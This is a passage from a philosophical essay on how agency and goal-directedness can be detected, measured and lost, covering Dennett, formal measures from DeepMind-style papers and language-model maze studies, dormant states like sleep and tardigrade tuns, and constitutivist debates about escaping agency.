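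The choice of frame is arbitrary only if no frame is better than the others, and the examples don't show that. Wherever we draw the boundary around the person with the stick, there is an agent inside it. The reward of zero, like the lectern's desire, is consistent with every behaviour, so we can't use it to predict any. If we say that the broken thermostat wants a room at 20°C, we can't predict anything that we couldn't already predict from its being stuck. The fixed rule responds to its inputs but doesn't learn from them. The same word is used for both properties, and once we say which one we mean, we have no choice of frame left to make.

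The choice of causal variables is harder to dismiss, since no model includes everything. But some omissions are mistakes. If a model of a heating system leaves out the sensor, an experimenter can discover the omission by warming the sensor and seeing the heater switch off.

Abel and colleagues allow for this reply. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they mention predictive power as a candidate. If that principle or another is defensible, the choices aren't arbitrary.

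Dennett accepted that the observer would still have some freedom. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman called Ella will do by crediting her with somewhat different beliefs and desires. Out of 100 predictions, they might both be right in 85 cases and both wrong in 5, with Brown alone right in 5 and Jones alone right in the other 5. Each is right 90 times, and if their mistakes have no pattern, neither can use them to improve. Dennett held that there would then be two equally real patterns, and that the choice between them would be up to the observer. But somebody who used Ella's horoscope would do no better than chance. Brown and Jones also agree that Ella is an agent, and differ only about what she believes and wants.

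### Fit and usefulness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticize formal measures built on Dennett's idea. These measures score how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score shows only how well a model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

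Several of their examples concern a mouse in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it is looking for some. Even if the mouse runs straight to a piece of cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger.

An experimenter can deal with the empty maze by putting cheese in it. The other difficulty is the problem of surplus goals again. Being unsure whether the mouse wants cheddar in particular is no reason to doubt that it wants food.

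Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside artificial neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell which task a network had learned from its internal weights. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode their goals directly. But one could presumably tell which task a network had learned by giving it a few examples and looking at its answers, so there was a fact about what it had learned that the program failed to detect.

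In their general argument, Rajcic and Søgaard move too quickly from "relational" to "not objective". Dennett pointed out that a nautical chart of the Maine coast is more useful to a sailor there than a road map of Kansas, because it represents the coast accurately. Whether a chart fits depends on how it relates to the coast, not on anyone's opinion. The same could be true of a model in which a mouse has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard do accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them, which is good advice because a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

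In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) make usefulness part of what a goal is. They write that a goal exists whenever goal-based methods, whether from engineering or psychology, give "good traction on the system (prediction and control)". Because control matters as well as prediction, a researcher has to interfere with the system and see how it copes, rather than only watch it. By this test, a thermostat has a goal but a piece of granite doesn't.

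Levin and Resnik suggest judging a description by how much people can achieve with it and how little effort that takes. In one of their examples, a treatment in the first 24 hours led a vertebrate's leg to regrow over a year and a half. Nobody had to direct each cell, which Levin and Resnik see as a sign that the cells can solve much of the problem themselves.

Efficiency can't be the whole test, because a spark that burns down a forest also produces a large effect from a small input. The leg would be different in that its cells reach much the same shape even if something disturbs them along the way. Levin and Resnik do require persistence and plasticity. The marble in the bowl has both in the undemanding sense, but crediting it with a goal adds nothing to what we can predict from the shape of the bowl.

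Levin and Resnik also describe the detection of agency as "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". These terms fit together more easily if they describe detection rather than agency itself, because an observer can be wrong about whether something is an agent only if the answer doesn't depend on what she thinks. Detection can still depend on the observer, just as an astronomer may need a better telescope to see a faint star that is already there.

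### When a new description looks like a loss

If judgements of agency are relative to a frame, a system can seem to stop being an agent when only the frame has changed. An engineer who says that a thermostat wants the room warm may stop talking that way after learning how it works. A journalist who asks what a company wants may start asking what each of its directors wants instead.

Holding the frame fixed distinguishes such cases from real losses. An inspector might test a heating system by opening a window. She draws the boundary around the sensor, the switch and the heater, and counts the system as pursuing a target of 20°C if it brings the room back to that temperature. It does so on Monday, but when she repeats the test on Friday, the room stays cold. Her frame is the same, so something has happened to the system, perhaps a loose wire.

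But on Friday a colleague might look at the heater alone, notice that it gives off heat whenever it gets current, and report that nothing there has a goal. To find out whether a goal has disappeared since Monday, we should consider the heater alone on Monday too. It had no goal then either, so his report is not evidence of a change.

The circumstances have to be the same too, because even a working heating system stays off when the room is already warm.

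An observer who holds the frame fixed should keep the same rule for deciding what counts as a goal, even if the goal itself changes. A goal might be anything the system goes back to after an interruption. If a woman sells her bakery and takes up weaving, an observer who looks only for baking will wrongly report that she has stopped pursuing anything. The system's boundary also needs a rule rather than a list of parts, because bodies replace their materials and companies replace their staff.

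Even when frames are held fixed, the same change can end a system's agency under one frame and not under another. Someone who can no longer plan past the afternoon has stopped being an agent if only goals at least a month away count, but not if goals at any distance do. Both answers are correct relative to their frames, and the person really has changed. The case that a system has stopped being an agent is much stronger when it no longer qualifies under any of the reasonable frames it used to meet.

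On Dennett's account, a system would really stop being an agent if the pattern in its behaviour disappeared, and this could happen gradually. In the pictures of dots, describing the dots as bars saves at most about 170 of the 900 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, at most about 70 when a third are wrong, and none when half are. Someone whose behaviour fitted her beliefs and desires less and less well might gradually stop being an agent in the same way.

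She might also come to resemble the lectern if she sat in a chair all day, because anyone could then predict her behaviour without mentioning what she wanted. But we could also use the intentional stance to predict what she would do if somebody called her name or took away her lunch. Until someone tries these things, her stillness doesn't show that the pattern has gone.

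## Can goal-directedness be measured, and can it fall to zero?

We can calculate how far the pattern in Dennett's dots has faded, but we have no equally good calculation for a person. Since 2018, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed formal tests for goals in much simpler systems, mostly mice and moving shapes on small grids. These tests let us say more exactly what it would mean for a goal to fade and whether it could fade to zero.

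### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a statistical comparison. The paper describes a device by how it responds to each situation, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Any behaviour can be described either way, so the paper compares which kind of description predicts the behaviour better.

Their test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, each move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations, and about 10¹⁴ different devices that always respond to a given situation in the same way. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some mistakes. An observer who starts out undecided can then use Bayes' rule:

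P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

P(moves | agent) averages over all four balloons and all error rates, and P(moves | device) averages over all the devices, including unreliable ones. Both probabilities are tiny, so the table gives their negative natural logarithms. A lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
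|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the gap is 6.85, so its moves were about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable for an agent as for a device. An agent can also change goals. Another triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a second. It looked like a device (64.49 for a device, 92.14 for an agent) when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout. When they allowed for occasional changes of goal, the figure for an agent improved to 30.30.

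The random triangle shows a weakness of the method. Assigning equal probability to each of the four possible moves would give a score of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either hypothesis. So the 8% probability that the triangle was an agent means only that one bad explanation was slightly less bad than the other, not that the triangle had a little agency.

Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to classify as goal-directed. It only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

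How much shorter the agent description is than the device description depends on what the observer can compute. With unlimited computing power, she could describe any agent as a device that carries out the agent's calculations, and this description would be longer by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. This is Nozick's problem of the Martians again, and the penalty amounts to assuming that the observer has limited computing power.

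### What would it do if the world worked differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge something else if it learned that its customers cared more about price. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

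Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it aims left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore aim right. The experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two figures swap, and the mouse should start aiming left. She could also leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Then it should aim left in order to end up on the right.

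In symbols, she is looking for a case in which

P(policy | do(*q* = 0.9)) ≠ P(policy | do(*q* = 0.1)),

where "do" means that she sets the value herself and holds everything else fixed. A wind-up toy that always turns right would get the cheese as often as the mouse at first, but it would go on turning right after she moved the cheese.

Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should also stop adjusting to the cheese. A system that still adjusted would be responding to the cheese for some reason other than what its choice could achieve. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every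 goal if the agents always choose the best policy, the experimenter can change every relevant part of the world, and a few other conditions hold.

The contingency degradation test on rats is an experiment of this kind, and most rats pass it. A thermostat fails because, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, a thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 16°C will keep switching the cooler on and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes.

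A bacterium presumably gets the same result as the thermostat. *E. coli* keeps swimming towards chemicals it can't use, although natural selection might eventually change that. Anyone who is sure that a single bacterium is an agent will think this test is too strict, or will have to say that the bacterium is an agent only in combination with its evolutionary history.

The test gives only a yes or a no, so it is poorly suited to studying how agency declines. Kenton and colleagues note that it works only if the outcome matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. A mouse that was losing interest in cheese would pass until its policy stopped changing, and then fail. In the essay *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards and how many kinds of change it can adapt to. With these measures,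 a researcher might notice the mouse becoming slower to follow the cheese long before it stopped following it.

### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures goal-directedness by degree. It uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the system prefers. The system's goal-directedness is how much better one could predict its choices by assuming that it pursues this utility function, more or less competently, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

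Their mouse starts in the middle of a grid and sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It goes either towards the cheese or away from it. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of competence:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

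The number β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the cheese. If β is 0, it goes towards the cheese half the time. If β is ln 2, the probability is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, and as β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1. MacDermott and colleagues choose this formula because, of all the policies with a given average success, it describes the most random one, and so adds no assumptions about how the mouse succeeds. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, so they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a system that makes several choices, it is

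max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/*n*) ) ],

where *n* is the number of options at each choice, the sum runs over all the choices, and E is the average over what the system really does.

For the mouse, which makes one choice between two options, the best β is the one that matches how often it really goes to the cheese. If that happens with probability *p*, the score is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

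At 80%, this is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.69, or about 0.19.

| How often it goes to the cheese | Best β | Accuracy assuming the goal | Accuracy assuming chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.67 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

We can read the rows as the history of one mouse that is gradually losing interest in cheese. Its goal and its distance from the cheese stay the same, but it pursues the cheese less. The score drops much faster than the percentage of times it goes to the cheese. A mouse that still goes to the cheese 80% of the time has lost nearly three quarters of its score, and at 60% it has about 3% left. The score reaches zero only when the cheese makes no difference to which way the mouse goes, which can happen while the mouse is still awake and running about.

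A score very close to zero is hard to tell from zero. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score can be seen as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance. Suppose an observer wants the mouse's choices to be 20 times as probable if it is pursuing cheese as they would be by chance. She needs ln 20, or about 3.0, units of evidence. A mouse that always goes to the cheese provides this in five choices, and one that goes there 80% of the time provides it in about 16 on average. A mouse at 60% would need about 150. If she watches only 20 of that mouse's choices, she may easily conclude that it has no interest in cheese.

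MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a program that crosses a 4-by-10 grid towards a goal square, next to a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made more of its moves random, the score for its intended goal fell from 2.4 at 10% random moves to 0.20 at 50% and 0.003 at 70%. They also used a neural network to search for the goal, defined by the program's position on the grid, that best fit its behaviour. The score for the best-fitting goal was higher but also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.10, so no other goal of this kind replaced the intended one.

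### What a zero can mean

A score of zero applies only to the goals someone has tested. Suppose the mouse always goes left. Since the cheese is on the left half the time, the mouse scores 0 for cheese, but it scores the maximum of 0.69 for being on the left. Testing every possible goal wouldn't solve this, because any system that never acts at random gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. They add that failing to find evidence of goal-directedness is not evidence that a system has none.

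The score also depends on which circumstances the observer takes into account. Suppose a mouse runs to the cheese every morning, when it is hungry, and avoids it every afternoon, when it is full. Over the whole day, the mouse goes to the cheese half the time, which gives a score of zero. If the observer takes the time of day into account, the mouse scores 0.69 in both the morning and the afternoon.

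The mouse gets the same score in the afternoon because always avoiding the cheese is as easy to predict as always seeking it. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time likewise scores 0.19, the same as a mouse at 80%. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes some sense if the aim is to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. A mouse that went from loving cheese to dreading it would then move from 0.69 to −0.69, and it would be a mistake to say that it stopped being an agent when its score passed through zero.

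The most serious problem in studying lapses of agency is that a system that can no longer affect an outcome looks the same as one that has stopped pursuing it. Suppose somebody puts the mouse in a tube that carries it to the cheese on half of the trials, whichever way it tries to go. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so the mouse scores zero for cheese, however hungry it is. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse near a black hole, which ends up in the hole wherever it runs. They point out that when a system has no influence, every way of behaving scores zero, so we can't learn anything about the mouse from its score.

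The observer can tell the two apart by also reporting the highest score that any policy could have earned in the same situation. A mouse that has lost interest in cheese scores 0 out of a possible 0.69, while the mouse in the tube scores 0 out of a possible 0. She could also open the tube and see where the mouse goes. A system that loses power over one outcome may still have power over others. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones waters his lawn because this makes the grass greener. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden.

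Knowing the highest possible score is also useful because larger problems allow larger scores. The score is at most the sum of ln *n* over all the choices, where *n* is the number of options in each choice. This limit is 0.69 for one choice between two options, 6.93 for ten such choices and 13.86 for ten choices among four options. A person who moved from a large house to a single room might have fewer choices to make each day, so her score could fall even if she pursued everything she still could with the same determination.

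A score can also fall because the task has become easier. In a second experiment on the grid, MacDermott and colleagues used only programs that made the best possible moves. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it was three squares, and 18.9 when it was four. The larger goals produced lower scores because more policies would have reached them, so reaching them was weaker evidence that the program was trying to.

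### Weak interest or poor ability?

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time may want it only a little, or may want it a lot and have a poor sense of smell. We can't use the score to separate how much the mouse wants the cheese from how well it chooses. Doubling the utility function from ±1 to ±2 doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. This is sensible, since the units of utility are arbitrary.

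Separating goal-directedness from ability requires measuring ability independently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has for a given goal, so a system with limited abilities can still be fully goal-directed. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from its performance on parts of a task, then checked whether it applied them to the whole task. Most models did not fully do so, especially when they had to gather information.

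Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, when they had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through mazes. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Harder mazes are enough to explain this decline, although the results alone would look like the model was pursuing its goal less strongly. Mirroring or rotating a maze, which leaves it equally hard, made no significant difference.

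But not all of the model's mistakes were random. One set of mazes had a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. These moves look more like the pursuit of another goal than noise, but an observer who tested only for the goal at the end of the maze would count them as noise. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that looked bad may therefore have been reasonable given where that map placed the model.

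### Does the rule itself change?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think looking for goals in behaviour is the wrong place to start. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain may be unable to act because of its body. They treat agency as a capacity and look for it in how a system turns inputs into outputs. They distinguish three classes of system, using *I* for the input and *R* for the response.

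- Class I: *R* = α*I* + noise. The system has no memory. It may respond more or less strongly at different times, but the input never affects how strongly.
- Class II: *R* = *T*[*I*] + noise. The system transforms the input in a more complicated way and may remember earlier inputs, but the rule *T* stays the same.
- Class III: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). The rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done.

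Kagan and colleagues claim that every agent belongs to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. To show how one could check, they simulated one device from each class. The Class I device was a switch that they describe as a thermostat. The Class II device was a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has already received. The Class III device was the memristor with slow adjustments added, modelled on how the body's receptors adapt.

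They fed the devices regular waves and plotted output against input. They fitted straight lines to successive four-second stretches of the record to see whether the strength of the response changed. They also measured how far each reversal of the output lagged behind the input.

| Device | Output plotted against input | Strength of response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | Points that fall on two fixed lines | Constant | None |
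| Memristor | A loop that it keeps retracing | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that drifts | Keeps changing | Grows steadily |

The measurements separate the devices, but Kagan and colleagues built them to differ in exactly these ways, so the results don't show that agents must belong to Class III. Their thermostat also switches between two settings on a fixed timetable, whatever its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same thing.

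A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one calls the rule. The adaptive memristor adjusts its own sensitivity, but always by the same equations. If we treat its current sensitivity as part of its memory, we can describe it as a Class II device with a larger memory. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar complaint about the causal test. The test requires someone to label certain variables as the rules by which others behave, and the same mouse counts as an agent only with these labels.

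Even if we settle on a definition of the rule, the condition for Class III has little to do with whether a system still pursues anything. An animal that could no longer learn might drop out of Class III but hunt as much as before. The adaptive memristor is in Class III, yet few people would say that it wants anything.

### A system that wants nothing

Suppose a mouse becomes indifferent to every outcome but still moves around. If it moves at random, its goal-directedness score is zero for every goal. But if it happens to turn left every time, it scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, the same as a mouse that likes being there.

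Orseau and colleagues' comparison classifies an indifferent system as probably a device, whether it moves at random or runs in circles. This result depends on their list of goals, which contains only the four balloons. Suppose they had added a fifth agent that wants nothing and so picks every move at random, and had weighted all five equally. For the triangle that moved at random, the figure for an agent would have improved from 144.11 to about 140.2. Because it had no preferences, the triangle would then have counted as an agent with a probability of about 0.8.

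The causal test handles indifference best. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good policies always settles on the same one. All policies are equally good for an indifferent mouse, so it will keep the same one whatever the experimenter does to the cheese or the ice. She can also distinguish a mouse that turns left for no reason from one that wants to be on the left by putting both on ice that usually carries them opposite to where they aim. The mouse that wants to be on the left will learn to aim right, while the indifferent one will keep aiming left.

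This works only if the mouse can find out that something has changed. A mouse that slept through the experiment wouldn't change its policy either, even though it would probably still want cheese when it woke up.

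## When has a system stopped being an agent, and when is it only inactive?

A sleeping mouse, a mouse that has lost all interest in cheese, and a dead mouse will all ignore the cheese in an experiment. To tell them apart, we have to find out what each mouse could still do, as well as what it is doing now. The distinction between what something can do and what it is doing goes back at least to Aristotle.

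### Having knowledge and using it

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which a man can know his letters. In the first, he hasn't learned them but can, because he is human. In the second, he has learned them and can use that knowledge whenever he likes if nothing stops him, so he still knows them while thinking about something else. In the third, he is using the knowledge, for example by recognising a letter as an A.

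An agent that stops work for the evening seems to remain an agent, just as a man who closes his book still knows how to read. It seems to stop being an agent when it loses the underlying capacity, just as the man would lose his ability to read if a stroke destroyed his knowledge, and would have to learn his letters again.

Sleepers complicate this distinction, as Aristotle noticed in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk has his knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another, because he can't use it at will until he wakes up, regains his sanity or sobers up.

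Modern philosophers might say that something is blocking a disposition, meaning a tendency that a thing can have without showing it. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. If someone packs it in foam and drops it, it won't break, but the foam has only masked its fragility. If someone toughens the glass instead, it is no longer fragile. The glass survives the fall either way, so we can't tell whether it is still fragile until we drop it without the foam.

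### Sleep and anaesthesia

A woman in deep, dreamless sleep is still an agent and is only inactive. She isn't pursuing anything, at least in the ordinary sense, but she still has her memories and skills, and she still intends to see the dentist at nine. An alarm clock would wake her, and so might somebody saying her name. Even in silence, her brain would end the sleep after some hours.

A patient under general anaesthetic does not wake even when a surgeon cuts her open. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of a chemical that the brain uses to quieten its own nerve cells. When the anaesthetist stops the infusion, the drug's level in her brain falls, and she usually wakes within minutes. Nobody has to teach her to want things again. She kept her capacity to act while she was unconscious, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile.

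Someone can therefore have the capacity to act even if no event around her would get her to act. A patient might have a pump that sedates her as soon as her brain begins to prepare a movement. She would never manage to do anything, whatever happened in the room, but between attempts nothing would be wrong with her.

For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 20°C and stop her heart. The electrical activity of her brain stops too, sometimes for half an hour. Patients who recover well wake up with their memories and plans. So whatever makes them agents can survive a pause in brain activity, presumably because it lies in the connections between brain cells. This is a problem for the suggestion that a person's habits and brain activity form a self-maintaining network, if the network has to keep running. Its supporters could reply that the network can pause, which is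 much more plausible than saying that one agent ended during the operation and another just like her began.

We have to limit what counts as removing an obstacle, though, because even a corpse would act if we could reverse every change that death had made. Unblocking a capacity is different from rebuilding it. A patient wakes when the anaesthetic propofol wears off without anything being repaired, whereas a patient who relearns to speak after a stroke has regained an ability she had lost. Doctors can't always tell whether a capacity is blocked or lost. For example, swelling in the brain may only be stopping some cells from working, or may already have killed them, and it can take days to find out.

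### A dried-out tardigrade

Tardigrades are eight-legged animals about half a millimetre long, and many live in damp moss. When the moss dries out, a tardigrade pulls in its legs, curls into a barrel shape called a tun and loses nearly all its water. Its metabolism falls to a tiny fraction of the normal rate, often too low to measure. It can stay like this for years and may be walking again within an hour of getting wet.

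A dried tardigrade's cells keep their structure, and water would revive it. This differs a little from waking an animal from anaesthesia, because it requires adding something instead of removing an obstacle. A pianist keeps the ability to play when there is no piano in the house, but loses it without hands. Water is hard to classify as either kind of absence because it is part of a tardigrade's surroundings and also makes up most of its body.

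Suppose a researcher has two tardigrades that have dried into tuns, and she has damaged one beyond recovery in an oven. They look the same, and neither is doing anything. When she adds water, only the undamaged one starts walking. The two already differed while dry, and it is natural to say that only one still had the capacity to act.

If agency depends on continuing self-maintenance, it is hard to distinguish the two tuns (dried tardigrades), because neither is maintaining itself to any real extent. A defender of this view could consistently say that both tardigrades stopped being agents and that one later became an agent again. But she would then have to explain why that one was so much closer to being an agent while dry, and she could hardly do so without mentioning what it was still able to do.

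### A thermostat with nothing to do

A thermostat set to 20°C leaves the heater off when the room is at 20°C, but it is not dormant. Its control loop keeps running, much as Ferrero's sailor keeps watch while the wind is fair, and a cold draught would make it start the heater. If a thermostat is an agent at all, it is exercising its agency even while the heater is off, whereas the sleeping woman, who is far more capable, is not exercising hers.

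We can't tell whether a thermostat has stopped being an agent or is only inactive just by watching the heater. Suppose the thermostat can turn the heater on or off at each reading, and ten readings in a row are exactly 20°C. Leaving it off is the right choice every time, so the thermostat gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure (10 × ln 2, or about 6.93). A thermostat whose sensor has jammed at 20°C gets the same score. We could tell the two apart only if the room's temperature changed.

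An agent may need to act again after satisfying a goal, since a draught can change the temperature of a room at any time. But some goals are over once the agent has achieved them. If a woman wanted to climb Mont Blanc and has climbed it, nothing can undo that. She remains an agent because she has other goals and can take up new ones. A robot might instead be built to drive to one particular rock and switch off its navigation when it arrives, with no way of accepting another destination. If it was an agent on the way, it would stop being one when it reached the rock.

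### Can anyone leave agency?

People can also make themselves inactive on purpose, for instance by taking a sleeping pill. Whether they can actually stop being agents matters to a dispute about where norms come from.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, argues that an event is a person's action because it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force at work in her. On this view, to act is to hold oneself together, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. David Velleman thinks action aims instead at self-understanding. Both are constitutivists, who hope to derive the norms of practical reason from what agency requires. Someone who systematically ignored those norms wouldn't be acting, just as someone who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess.

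The rules of chess give people reasons only if they are playing, and nobody has to play. David Enoch raised the same objection about agency in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agency requires. The shmagent accepts that nobody can act without this aim, but asks what reason there is to act at all. Enoch argued that if there has to be a reason to be an agent, it can't come from the requirements of agency.

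Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within agency, since anyone who plays chess is acting, and so is anyone who decides to give it up. Second, agency is "closed" under reflection. A player can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time, but she can't suspend her agency while she considers whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons requires agency. Anyone who sincerely asks why she should be an agent is therefore already one. A creature that didn't care might make the same sounds, but it wouldn't be asking a question.

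Enoch also suggested that someone might take part in agency half-heartedly, under protest. Ferrero points out that people can pretend to play chess because pretending is a different activity from playing. They can't pretend to be agents in the same way, because pretending is itself an action.

Agents can still stop being agents. Ferrero says that this happens involuntarily when they fall asleep, lose consciousness or die, and that they can also do it on purpose. Someone who decides to take a sleeping pill is acting for a reason when she fetches the glass of water, and she goes on acting until the pill works. Agency can also end permanently without death. A person might fall into a permanent coma, or turn into one of Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary beings that observe the weather and think about it but can't act. She might also become what Frankfurt called a "wanton", a creature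 that is moved by its desires and doesn't care which of them move it. A wanton has lost only the kind of agency that involves responding to reasons, so it is still a lesser sort of agent.

It seems impossible, however, to stop being an agent simply because agency turns out to be unjustified. A chess player who discovers that she never had any reason to play can stop playing. An agent who discovered that she had no reason to be an agent should stop responding to reasons at once, but any step she took towards stopping would itself be a response to a reason, and so "one intentional action too many". Nobody can opt in to agency either, because only an agent can act.

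In 2009, Ferrero treated falling asleep as leaving agency, but in 2022 he said that an unconscious person still has the capacity for agency. These claims are compatible if he meant in 2009 that a sleeper only stops exercising this capacity. In that case, a sleeper is still an agent.

Enoch answered in 2011 that the shmagent doesn't need to exist, because the challenge is a problem agents face about their own commitments. That seems right, and Ferrero had already allowed in 2009 that agents can ask whether they have reason to go on being agents. But this dispute is about whether anyone can challenge the norms of agency from outside, and a person can lose her agency whichever side is right.

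Anyone who sets out to check whether they are still an agent is one, because setting out to check is an action. Other people therefore have to discover a complete lapse in agency, or the person has to find out about it afterwards. But other people can be wrong. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, warns that common negative assumptions about disability distort judgements about which forms of agency are defective. After a stroke, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could do little more than blink one eyelid. A visitor might have thought he was no longer an agent, but he dictated a book by blinking.

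### Wrongs that nobody commits

In *Can You Escape Agency by Falling Asleep?*, Cassol Leal (2023) argues that constitutivists can't say a person stops being an agent just because she falls asleep or a truck hits her. If she did, and if norms and responsibility both depend on agency, there could be a wrong that breaks no norm and for which no agent is responsible.

Suppose a night watchman falls asleep at his desk and thieves empty the warehouse. He still has the capacity to act, and in that sense he is still an agent. A constitutivist can therefore say that the norms still apply to him, and avoid the absurd conclusion that he escapes blame because he stopped being an agent. He may also have done something wrong while he was awake, if he came to work after two nights without sleep.

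An accident can destroy a person's capacity to act. If a truck hits a lifeguard on her way to the pool and leaves her in a permanent coma, nobody will be watching the swimmers. That is dangerous for them, but few people would say that she had wronged them. The situation seems bad, but it doesn't seem to involve a wrong by anyone.

Cassol Leal prefers to define agency so that neither falling asleep nor being hit by a truck can end it. Asking whether we have reason to be agents would then make as little sense as asking whether we have reason to be hobbits. This may help constitutivists answer Enoch, but it rules out lapses in agency by definition. The sleeping watchman and the lifeguard would still differ in what they could do, and we would need another word for that difference.

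### A court that contradicts itself

Each system discussed so far stopped acting because it was switched off, damaged or finished. A group can apparently fail as an agent even if all its members are awake and working hard.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, parties and universities can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and Pettit require an agent to have beliefs and desires or preferences, and to be able to process these states and act on them. The difficulty is that a group may be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent.

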